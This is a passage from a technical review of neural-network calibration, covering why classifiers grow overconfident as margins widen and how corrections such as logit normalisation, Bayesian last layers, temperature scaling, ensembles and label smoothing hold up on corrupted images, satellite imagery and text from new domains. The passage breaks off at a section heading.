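Cross-entropy, the training loss, keeps falling as margins widen but never reaches zero. For a correctly classified example with two classes, it is about 0.018 at a margin of 4, 0.0003 at a margin of 8 and 0.0000001 at a margin of 16. Once a network separates all its training examples, doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin and reduces the loss on every example, although no prediction changes. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) states that no finite weights minimise the loss, so driving it towards zero requires the weights to grow without limit. Real training stops long before that, but it still makes the weights larger.

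The network uses the same weights for every input, so larger weights also affect inputs that were not in the training data. In the example above, tripling the last layer's weights makes the margin grow by 1.5 per unit of distance instead of 0.5, so confidence reaches 0.993 at a distance of 3.3 instead of 10.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, separated a list of logits into its direction, which determines the predicted class, and its length, which affects only the confidence. During training on CIFAR-10, the average length kept increasing both for CIFAR-10 photographs and for house numbers, which were not in the training data.

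They then divided the logits by their length before computing the loss, which removed the incentive to increase that length. With ordinary training, one CIFAR-10 photograph and one unfamiliar image both got a confidence of 1.0. With the normalised loss, they got 0.66 and 0.14. The researchers also set a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs and tried it on six other image collections. The average share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 49.5% with ordinary training to 15.7% with the normalised loss. For CIFAR-100, it fell less, from 79.8% to 58.5%. The length of the logits is evidently a large part of the problem, though not all of it.

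Engineers have a reason to keep training a network even when its probabilities get worse, because its accuracy can still improve. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and found that its loss on test images began to rise while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The loss rose because the network had become so confident in its wrong answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, counteracts this overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found that increasing the penalty kept improving calibration well beyond the point where it was best for accuracy, so an engineer who tunes only for accuracy will choose too small a penalty for good calibration.

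Changing the training targets also stops the margin from growing forever. With two classes, if the target for the correct class is 0.9 instead of 1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2 and rises at larger margins. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) describes label smoothing and related penalties as replacing unlimited growth with a finite target for each example.

Overconfidence can arise without separable data or an oversized network. Lane cites a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, tends to be overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters. The proof concerns ordinary test data, so limiting the growth of the logits would not necessarily produce good calibration.

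### The Bayesian correction

Training ends with one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training data almost as well. Their predictions are similar near the data but can differ widely elsewhere. A Bayesian network averages the predictions from these sets, so it is less confident where the predictions differ.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, worked out what this does far from the data. They represent the plausible weights by a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained ones. In the version they mainly tested, its width comes from the curvature of the loss: where changing the weights barely affects the fit, the distribution is wide. An engineer can compute it after training without altering the network. For two classes, averaging over the distribution is approximately the same as shrinking the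 margin:

adjusted margin = margin ÷ √(1 + (π/8) × variance of the margin)

Near the training data, the variance is small and the margin hardly changes. Far away, the margin grows in proportion to distance, but so does its standard deviation, and the ratio of the two settles at a constant. If both grow by 0.5 per unit of distance, the earlier example becomes:

| Distance | Margin | Ordinary confidence | Adjusted confidence |
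| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.83 |

Adjusted confidence never rises above about 0.83, however far the input moves. Greater uncertainty about the weights lowers this ceiling, which would be 0.69 if the standard deviation grew by 1 per unit. The adjustment never changes the sign of the margin, so a two-class network keeps its predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues also prove that treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough to limit confidence, which means the method needs little computation.

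In their experiments, a network trained on two of the CIFAR-10 classes had an average confidence of 98.9% on noise images multiplied by 100. Temperature scaling lowered this only to 97.6%, while the Bayesian correction to the last layer lowered it to 50.6%, almost exactly 1/K, which is 50% for two classes.

The correction also lowered confidence on familiar images, from an average of 99.9% to 79.4% on genuine test images of two MNIST digits. Networks rarely misclassify these digits and the correction doesn't change their answers, so 79.4% is almost certainly too low. The researchers also used random noise to choose the distribution's width, then tested the method on noise. Their results therefore show how well it works when the engineer knows roughly what kind of bad input to expect.

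The proof covers only two classes, and results with more classes were uneven. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer version reduced average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10, but only from 100% to 99.9% for MNIST. A version that covers all the layers, which needs more computation, reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6%.

Even where it works, it only limits confidence to 0.83, but confidence on an invalid input should be 0.50. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute the remaining overconfidence to how slowly the variance grows. In a finite network, it grows with the square of the distance from the data, which is just fast enough to keep the adjusted margin constant. They add infinitely many extra ReLU features, which make the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The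 adjusted margin then shrinks towards zero, and the network becomes completely uncertain far from the data.

### Evidence that confidence falls

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes almost the opposite behaviour. As inputs became less like the training data, a network's outputs usually drifted towards a constant close to the best prediction that can be made without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. Ten equally common classes would get 10% each, while two classes split nine to one would get 90% and 10%. The drift therefore leads to low confidence only when no class dominates the training data.

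The researchers tested image and text models on eight datasets. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training set. The easier this was, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the constant. Some of their networks predicted a number with a margin of uncertainty, and this margin widened on strange inputs. It would have narrowed if all the outputs had simply shrunk.

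Kang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network and found that the weights of the later layers responded mainly to the few patterns of activity that the training data produced. Unfamiliar inputs only partly matched these patterns, so the signal weakened from layer to layer. The final output then came mostly from the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the signal at one of the last layers to zero, the output closely matched the class shares.

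The drift is only a tendency. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test photographs, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar inputs, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but stayed far above the 10% of an even guess among ten classes.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits with an attack designed to cause errors, the internal signal grew stronger instead of weaker, and the outputs moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to portraits for a network that estimates age. Its age estimates rose with the noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same portraits moved the outputs toward the constant, as usual. An input that looks strange to a person can still contain a strong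 version of a feature the network responds to, as the fooling images did.

Their evidence for text is weak. They used reviews by different Amazon customers as the unfamiliar set but, to enlarge the shift, kept only those that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the constant.

### When each picture holds

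The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues increase the input's length without changing its direction. Kang and colleagues mostly change its direction while its length stays within ordinary limits, and their supporting theorem assumes a maximum length.

In a two-class ReLU network, the margin might grow by 0.5 per unit of distance along a familiar direction and by 0.05 along an unfamiliar one. At distance 10, the margins are 5 and 0.5, so confidence is 0.993 for the familiar input and 0.62 for the unfamiliar one. Kang and colleagues found this pattern of lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Scaling the unfamiliar input up to distance 100 raises its margin to 5 and its confidence to 0.993, an effect that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks.

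The drift towards a constant therefore better describes how a network behaves on inputs of ordinary size that nobody has optimised, such as blurred photographs or pictures of something new. The ReLU theorem matters when a value can leave its usual range, such as a reading from a faulty sensor or the date in a long-range forecast. Neither applies well when someone searches for a confident input, because the search will find unfamiliar directions in which the margin grows quickly.

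Much of the overconfidence on ordinary-sized inputs may be unrelated to distance. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, ran experiments to separate the reasons softmax confidence fails on unfamiliar data. They attribute the failures less to extrapolation than to overlap. The last layer often represents an unfamiliar input in nearly the same way as a training example, so the classifier cannot assign them different confidences. Pretrained networks had less of this overlap.

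### Why the theorem doesn't explain confidence on text

The ReLU theorem doesn't apply to sentences, because it requires an input that can grow without limit. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 words and word fragments, and the model accepts at most 512 of them at a time. For each one, it looks up a list of numbers that it learned in training, so no sentence can give it the numbers for "excellent" multiplied by a hundred. The number of possible inputs is enormous but finite, so one of them must have the largest margin.

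The architecture of BERT and RoBERTa also limits the size of the signal. Both models repeatedly apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by its standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) come out the same. The network then rescales the list with weights that are fixed after training. In the standard implementations of both models, the list that represents the whole text also passes through a tanh function just before the classification layer, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The logits are weighted sums of these numbers, so they can't exceed a fixed limit.

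Recent theory supports the idea that normalisation limits a network's outputs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output of these networks grow without limit, but a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every input. In small curve-fitting experiments, the outputs of ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line outside the training range, while those of normalised networks soon levelled off.

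Their guarantee does not transfer directly to a finite classifier trained with cross-entropy. It also depends on how training chooses the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that other weights can fit the training data equally well and produce arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalisation. The outputs of any one trained network still have a limit, but it may be very high.

A network with limited logits can also still have confidence close to 100%. The smaller version of BERT passes 768 numbers to its classification layer. If the weights for two classes differ by an average of only 0.03, the largest margin that tanh allows is about 23, ignoring the constants, which gives a confidence of 0.9999999999. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 applies layer normalisation just before its classification layer, yet Gupta and colleagues found almost black images that it classified with more than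 99% confidence.

Normalisation thus rules out one cause of high confidence, but others remain possible. Shuffling a sentence doesn't make BERT's input larger, because the model looks up the same words and only their positions change. Overlap in the last layer is a more plausible cause, particularly if the classifier relies mostly on which words are present.

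## Does calibration survive when images are corrupted or come from a new source?

A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so researchers can compare a classifier's confidence on blurred photographs with its accuracy. In most of their experiments, confidence falls as the images get worse, but accuracy falls further, which leaves the classifier overconfident. The size of this gap depends on the network's design and on whether the probabilities come from one network or an average of several.

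### Wrong answers and unfamiliar pictures

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their classifiers on ordinary test images and pictures from other collections, as well as random noise. On the test images, average confidence in wrong answers was 86% for MNIST, 80% for CIFAR-10 and 66% for CIFAR-100. Confidence was usually higher for right answers, so it separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 97%, 93% and 87% respectively.

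The results for pictures from other collections were similar. The AUROC here compares the classifier's own test images with the unfamiliar ones.

| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Mean confidence | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs in black and white | 87% | 95% |
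| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |

Both photograph classifiers were less confident on real scenes than on Gaussian noise, on which each was 77% confident. How strange a picture looks to a person is evidently a poor predictor of how much a classifier's confidence will fall.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, and reported that it worked much better than the baseline of using the largest softmax probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described that baseline as hard to beat in general use.

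### Are larger and newer networks worse calibrated?

Guo and colleagues changed one feature at a time to find out what had made modern networks overconfident. In ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, the ECE on CIFAR-100 rose substantially when they added layers or put more filters in each layer. Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. The results suggested that the changes making networks more accurate were also making their confidence less reliable, though the researchers did not claim to have proved causes.

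Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image models from 16 families and found no such trend. Three recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the networks Guo and colleagues had tested: vision transformers, MLP-Mixer (which also uses no convolutions), and BiT (a set of ResNets pretrained on large image collections). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites the disagreement as a sign that the field has no consensus on calibration.

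Much of the conflict arises because the two groups made different comparisons. Guo and colleagues varied the size of networks within one family. Minderer and colleagues found the same effect within most families, where larger models tended to have a higher ECE after temperature scaling but made fewer errors. The improvement came from changing family. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, and making a BiT model larger or smaller did not close the gap.

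BiT was better calibrated than the older ResNets before temperature scaling, but after scaling its results were in line with those of Guo and colleagues. The two sets of ResNets had differed mainly in their overall level of confidence, which depends on details such as how long training lasts. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer remained better calibrated after scaling.

The choice of dataset also exaggerates the contrast. The 2017 paper's well-known 16.5-point ECE came from CIFAR-100. The two ImageNet networks in the same paper had ECEs of 5.5 and 6.3 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.9 and 2.0. Minderer and colleagues used ImageNet, so they compared newer models with networks that were only moderately overconfident.

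More pretraining data doesn't explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues pretrained the same BiT design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the resulting models had ECEs of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points. A larger BiT design had ECEs of 2.7, 3.1 and 2.4 points, with no steady trend. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated. The researchers suspect that the absence of convolutions matters, but none of these comparisons isolates its effect.

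They also tested CLIP, a vision-language model that picks the ImageNet class whose name best matches the picture and needs no training on ImageNet's labelled images. CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. This 2021 result comes from clean photographs, so it is weak evidence of how well CLIP is calibrated on corrupted ones.

### What happens as corruption increases

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the standard large comparison of calibration methods on corrupted images. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested both on images with 16 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the corruption became stronger.

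The researchers compared an ordinary network with three common remedies. The first was temperature scaling, fitted on clean images. The second was dropout, which switches off random units in the network; they left it on during testing and averaged 128 predictions for each image. The third was an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities from ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The table gives the ECE in points. The middle half of the corrupted test sets had an ECE between the lower and upper quartiles.

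| Dataset | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet | Dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
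| ImageNet | Ensemble | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, and it cut the median ECE on CIFAR-10 by more than half. But in the upper quartile, the scaled networks were still off by 18.0 and 12.9 points. An engineer who had checked them only on clean images would have expected an error of a point or two.

Ensembles stayed the best calibrated under strong corruption. As in a Bayesian network, averaging lowers confidence where the predictions differ. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Five networks gave most of the gain of a larger ensemble, but running five takes about five times as much computation as running one.

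Ovadia and colleagues also tried two methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain. On CIFAR-10, these had median ECEs of 13.6 and 13.5 points, slightly worse than the ordinary network. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that last-layer uncertainty limits confidence very far from the training data. Their guarantee gives little reason to expect good calibration on moderately corrupted images, because they used a different approximation and a blurred photograph isn't far from the training data in their sense.

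Temperature scaling worsened calibration on one dataset, which consisted of online advertisements rather than images. The researchers simulated a shift by replacing some of the advertisements' attributes with random new values. The median ECE was 9.7 points without scaling and 11.3 with it.

The best method also depends on the standard used to judge confidence. When the CIFAR-10 classifiers received images of house numbers, which belong to none of their classes, temperature scaling spread the probabilities most evenly of any method and so came closest to the 1/K standard. But the ensemble was better calibrated on corrupted photographs that still had labels.

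Minderer and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of corrupted ImageNet pictures, and on new photographs, drawings and sculptures of the ImageNet classes. Calibration worsened with corruption for every family, but more slowly for the newer designs, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, both before and after temperature scaling. Larger models were better calibrated under distribution shift, the reverse of the pattern on clean images.

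Minderer and colleagues found that the models with the best calibration on clean images also had the best calibration on several shifted collections. Ovadia and colleagues had found that a better ECE on clean images usually didn't carry over to shifted ones. Both findings can be right, because Ovadia and colleagues varied the calibration method on a fixed network design, whereas Minderer and colleagues varied the design. A number fitted after training can improve the ECE on clean images without changing how the network processes a blurred one.

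### Why a temperature fitted on clean images fails

Temperature scaling assumes that future images resemble the held-out images used to fit the temperature. If those images are all clean, the temperature does not account for how blur or cloud affects accuracy.

Suppose that temperature scaling has calibrated a two-class network on clean photographs. Among photographs with a margin of 4, the network is 98% confident and right 98% of the time. If the photographs are blurred, many margins shrink and average confidence falls. But some blurred photographs still have a margin of 4, and the network is still 98% confident in those, though it is right about only 88% of them. Dividing the margins by a further 2 would correct this. With heavier blur, accuracy at the same margin might be 73%, and the margins would need to be divided by 4 instead. The correct temperature depends on the amount of blur,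 so a temperature fitted on clean photographs leaves the network overconfident on blurred ones.

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, worked this out exactly for a simplified network that classifies the points of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. A network calibrated on its original data still computes confidence from the margin in the usual way after the shift, but its accuracy at a given margin becomes:

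accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−κ × margin))

The number κ depends on how the graph's connections and the quality of its data have changed. It is 1 when nothing has changed, and the network becomes overconfident when κ falls below 1. A temperature of 1/κ restores calibration. In the example above, κ is 0.5 for the lighter blur and 0.25 for the heavier one.

The formula comes from graphs, so it doesn't predict κ for photographs, but Bahi's experiments help explain why calibration fails after a shift. Refitting a single temperature with labels from the shifted data restored calibration on all five of his real graphs, so one temperature was enough if it was fitted after the shift. But a deployed system seldom has labels for its new inputs. Bahi's own method, which estimates accuracy without labels, halved the calibration gap on simulated shifts but was unreliable on the real graphs.

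Even a refitted temperature can leave a network miscalibrated when inputs vary in quality. Suppose half of the photographs are clean and half are heavily blurred, and that at a margin of 4 the network correctly classifies about 98% of the clean ones and 73% of the blurred ones. A temperature of about 2.2 would set its confidence to 86% on both, matching its overall accuracy, but the network would be about 12 points underconfident on clean photographs and 12 points overconfident on blurred ones.

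### Satellite images under cloud

A recent test used models pretrained on far more varied data than the networks of 2019. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was a simple baseline of random filters. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a classification layer on top, as is common in this field. They tested the classifiers on four collections of satellite and aerial images, adding artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

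On clean images, the two groups of pretrained encoders were about equally accurate and well calibrated. Those trained on satellite images averaged 84.7% accuracy and an ECE of 3.4 points, compared with 83.9% and 3.8 points for the others. Corruption made almost all the encoders overconfident.

Confidence can fall a long way and still be too high, as these results show. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on average confidence. The ECEs below are averages of the figures Lehmann and colleagues report for each of the 16 encoders.

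| Images | Accuracy | ECE, in points | Upper limit on mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 84% | 4 | 88% |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | 13 | 79% |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 35 | 69% |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 50 | 65% |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 15% | 59 | 74% |

The true averages under corruption are probably close to these limits, because nearly all the error was overconfidence. By the same reasoning, mean confidence on clean images was at least 80%. Cloud at level 3 therefore lowered mean confidence by at least 11 points, while accuracy fell by 50 points. A user who plotted only average confidence might take the drop as evidence that the classifiers were responding to the cloud, without knowing how much accuracy they had lost.

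At level 5, cloud covers the whole image, and a person might be unable to name what lies beneath it. High confidence would still be a mistake, because both calibration and the 1/K standard require low confidence when the label can't be recovered from the image.

Confidence also became a worse guide to which images a classifier would get wrong. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved when they set aside the 10% of images on which a classifier was least confident. The improvement shrank to roughly zero as corruption grew, and became slightly negative for a few encoders under severe corruption. At that point, sending the least confident images to a person would have caught hardly more errors than sending images chosen at random.

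The researchers fitted a temperature for each classifier on 400 clean images. Under cloud at level 3, scaling with these temperatures changed the average ECE of the satellite-trained encoders from 40.0 to 40.3 points, and that of the encoders trained on ordinary photographs from 24.1 to 25.1. Some individual encoders changed more, with ECE falling by 6.6 points for Prithvi and rising by 6.9 for Swin-Tiny. The rise would be expected if Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images, because its fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise confidence on all images, including cloudy ones, where confidence was already too high.

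That would also explain why Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all 16 encoders on clean images, at 6.4 points, but the lowest under cloud at level 3, at 9. The encoders' ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07.

This seems to contradict Minderer and colleagues, who found that the models best calibrated on clean images stayed among the best calibrated under shift. But the 16 encoders differed by less than 5 points of ECE on clean images, and three of the four test collections had only about 1,000 images each, so part of the ranking may be due to chance. Minderer and colleagues compared models that differed much more, most of which had been trained or fine-tuned in full on the task.

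Ensembles helped only partially and unevenly. Under cloud at level 5, an ensemble lowered the ECE of one satellite-trained encoder by 18.2 points but raised Prithvi's by 2.7. These ensembles were weaker than those of Ovadia and colleagues because each was five classification layers on the same encoder. If the encoder represents a cloudy field as a lake, all five layers receive the same misleading numbers.

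The largest reduction came from replacing the classification layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that averages over many functions that could fit the training data. Under heavy cloud, this roughly halved the signed error (average confidence minus accuracy) and left accuracy about the same. But it tripled the ECE on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points, so an operator whose images are mostly clear would usually get worse calibration.

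### Why the satellite encoders were more overconfident

Encoders trained on satellite images were no more accurate on corrupted satellite images, such as cloudy ones, than encoders trained on ordinary photographs. On average, they also had a higher ECE for every type of corruption at every level.

Lehmann and colleagues found a possible reason in the encoders' outputs. They compared the outputs for clean and corrupted versions of the same images, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another. Similarity averaged about 0.82 for the satellite-trained encoders and 0.61 for the others. Corruption destroyed as much useful information in both groups, but it changed the satellite-trained encoders' outputs less. The classification layer receives only those outputs, so the smaller change gave it less basis for lowering its confidence. Pearce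 and colleagues described a similar overlap, in which a network represents an unfamiliar input much like a familiar one.

This explanation rests on a correlation across a few encoders. One of them, Panopticon, also had stable outputs but made the fewest confident errors of this kind. The two groups differed in size, design and training method as well as in their training images. Pretraining on ordinary photographs, for instance, often includes deliberately blurred or recoloured copies, which could have made those encoders either more sensitive to damage or better prepared for it.

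The corruptions were also artificial. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark with real changes of place, sensor and date, on which eight satellite models lost roughly 15 to 20 percent of their performance. Pretraining on satellite images gave no advantage there either. EarthShift doesn't measure confidence, but accuracy on its new data hardly depended on how the models were fine-tuned. Lehmann and colleagues take this as a hint that fine-tuning the whole encoder wouldn't fix the overconfidence, though they didn't try it.

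## Are fine-tuned transformers calibrated on text from another domain?

Like image classifiers, text classifiers usually become overconfident on text from a new source. The size of their calibration error depends at least as much on their training as on how hard the new text is. Two groups fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same dataset and reached almost the same accuracy, but one group's classifier had at least nearly four times the calibration error of the other's.

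### Three tasks, six datasets

In the best-known experiment, Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on one dataset for each of three tasks. They tested each classifier on held-out examples from that dataset and on a second dataset for the same task from a different source. They chose tasks where accuracy is much lower on the second dataset.

- For natural language inference, they trained on SNLI and also tested on MNLI, which covers ten types of written and spoken English.
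- For paraphrase detection, they trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) and also tested on TwitterPPDB, where two tweets count as paraphrases if they share a link.
- For commonsense reasoning, they trained on SWAG, where the classifier picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. They also tested on HellaSWAG, which has the same format but exploits the statistical biases of pretrained models.

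For comparison, they trained two older models: Decomposable Attention (DA), which has 382,000 parameters, and ESIM, which has 4 million. Both start from existing representations of single words and were not pretrained on whole sentences. The figures are averages over five training runs, and the ECE uses ten bins.

| Trained on → tested on | Model | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | ECE, familiar | ECE, new |
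| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI → MNLI | DA | 84.6% | 57.1% | 1.02 | 8.79 |
| | ESIM | 88.3% | 60.9% | 1.33 | 12.78 |
| | BERT | 90.0% | 73.5% | 2.54 | 7.03 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2% | 78.8% | 1.93 | 3.62 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | DA | 85.9% | 83.4% | 3.37 | 9.79 |
| | ESIM | 87.8% | 84.0% | 3.65 | 8.38 |
| | BERT | 90.3% | 87.6% | 2.71 | 8.51 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1% | 86.7% | 2.33 | 9.55 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | DA | 46.8% | 32.5% | 5.98 | 40.37 |
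| | ESIM | 52.1% | 32.1% | 7.01 | 19.57 |
| | BERT | 79.4% | 34.5% | 2.49 | 12.62 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5% | 41.7% | 1.76 | 11.93 |

On familiar text, RoBERTa's ECE was never above 2.33 points. On new text, it ranged from 3.62 to 11.93.

The loss of accuracy on a new domain is a poor guide to the loss of calibration. RoBERTa lost 12 points of accuracy on MNLI, but its ECE rose by less than 2 points. On tweets, it lost only 4 points of accuracy, but its ECE rose by more than 7. If nearly all of the calibration error on tweets was overconfidence, RoBERTa's average confidence there was about 96%. Its average confidence on Quora questions, the kind of text it had trained on, was at most 93.4% (accuracy plus ECE), so it was probably more confident on the tweets.

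On HellaSWAG, by contrast, RoBERTa's average confidence fell by at least 27 points, from at least 80.7% on SWAG to at most 53.6%. Accuracy fell by 41 points, to 41.7%, where guessing would give 25%. As with the satellite images under cloud, confidence fell a long way but not far enough to match accuracy.

The HellaSWAG result is less reliable than it looks. Desai and Durrett split the development set into two halves of 5,021 examples and used one for the main test. On the other half, RoBERTa had an accuracy of 59.0% and an ECE of 5.71 points, and BERT's ECE was 2.24 points instead of 12.62. Accuracies on two random halves of this size would typically differ by about a point, so the halves must have contained different sorts of examples. RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI also differed between halves, at 3.62 points on one and 1.41 on the other.

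### Is the error really 3.5 times lower?

Desai and Durrett state in their summary that pretrained models' calibration error on new domains can be up to 3.5 times lower than the older models'. That figure comes from MNLI, where RoBERTa had an ECE of 3.62 points and ESIM had 12.78. RoBERTa's error was 2.4 times lower than DA's.

ESIM is a weak baseline on MNLI, because it classified only 61% of the examples correctly, and a less accurate classifier can be overconfident by a wider margin. TwitterPPDB is a fairer comparison, because the four models' accuracies were within 5 points of one another. BERT's ECE there was about the same as ESIM's, and RoBERTa's was more than a point higher. On SNLI itself, both older models were better calibrated than both pretrained ones.

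Other experiments also give a mixed picture of pretraining. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, compared pretrained RoBERTa with the same network trained from random weights and with several simpler models. Pretraining lowered the ECE on two easy datasets but had almost no effect on MNLI or on a harder set of questions from Yahoo. It also raised confidence in wrong answers. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) found that fine-tuned BERT could be worse calibrated than an older convolutional network, and attributed this to the large capacity of pretrained models, which lets them overfit easily. According to *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023), Dan and Roth (2021) found that smaller pretrained transformers gave more reliable predictions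 than larger ones.

### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Desai and Durrett tried two corrections: temperature scaling, fitted on familiar text, and label smoothing, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class. With three classes, the other two get 0.05 each. The table shows RoBERTa's ECE in points.

| | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
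| Ordinary training | 1.93 | 3.62 | 2.33 | 9.55 | 1.76 | 11.93 |
| Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | 0.84 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 7.86 | 0.76 | 11.22 |
| Label smoothing | 6.38 | 4.50 | 6.11 | 8.91 | 8.81 | 2.14 |

Temperature scaling worked very well on familiar text and on MNLI, but hardly helped on HellaSWAG. Desai and Durrett also fitted temperatures directly to the new datasets. The result for MNLI was 1.25, close to the 1.16 fitted on SNLI. For TwitterPPDB it was 2.79, twice the 1.39 fitted on Quora questions, and for HellaSWAG it was 2.77, compared with 1.10 on familiar text. An engineer who has only familiar text can't tell whether the temperature fitted on it will be close to the one a new dataset requires.

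Label smoothing cut the calibration error on HellaSWAG from 11.93 points to 2.14, but raised it on SWAG from 1.76 to 8.81. The smoothed targets explain most of this trade-off. If a class is correct with probability p, its target averages 0.9 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.85 × p. A classifier that learned these targets perfectly and was right 91% of the time would have an average confidence of about 82%, almost 9 points too low.

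On unfamiliar text, the underconfidence from label smoothing offsets the usual overconfidence. The two nearly cancelled out on HellaSWAG. On MNLI, where RoBERTa had little overconfidence to offset, label smoothing made its ECE slightly worse, but it lowered BERT's from 7.03 points to 3.74. If we simply weight the ECEs on SWAG and HellaSWAG by each dataset's share of the inputs, label smoothing gives a lower average only when HellaSWAG makes up more than about 42% of the inputs.

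When Desai and Durrett applied temperature scaling to the smoothed SNLI classifier, its ECE rose from 6.38 to 8.70 points, even though a temperature below 1 should be able to correct uniform underconfidence. The formula predicts an error of almost exactly 8.70 points for a classifier that matches the smoothed targets, so they may have fitted the temperature to those targets instead of the true labels.

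The harm label smoothing does on familiar text also depends on how overconfident the classifier was before. Chen and colleagues trained a RoBERTa that was very overconfident on MNLI, and label smoothing lowered its ECE there from 9.5 points to 4.4. Its confidence fell from 97.6% to 88.1% on right answers and from 87.4% to 79.3% on wrong ones. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank slightly, so the improved ECE didn't come from a better ability to spot mistakes.

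### The same model and dataset with different confidence

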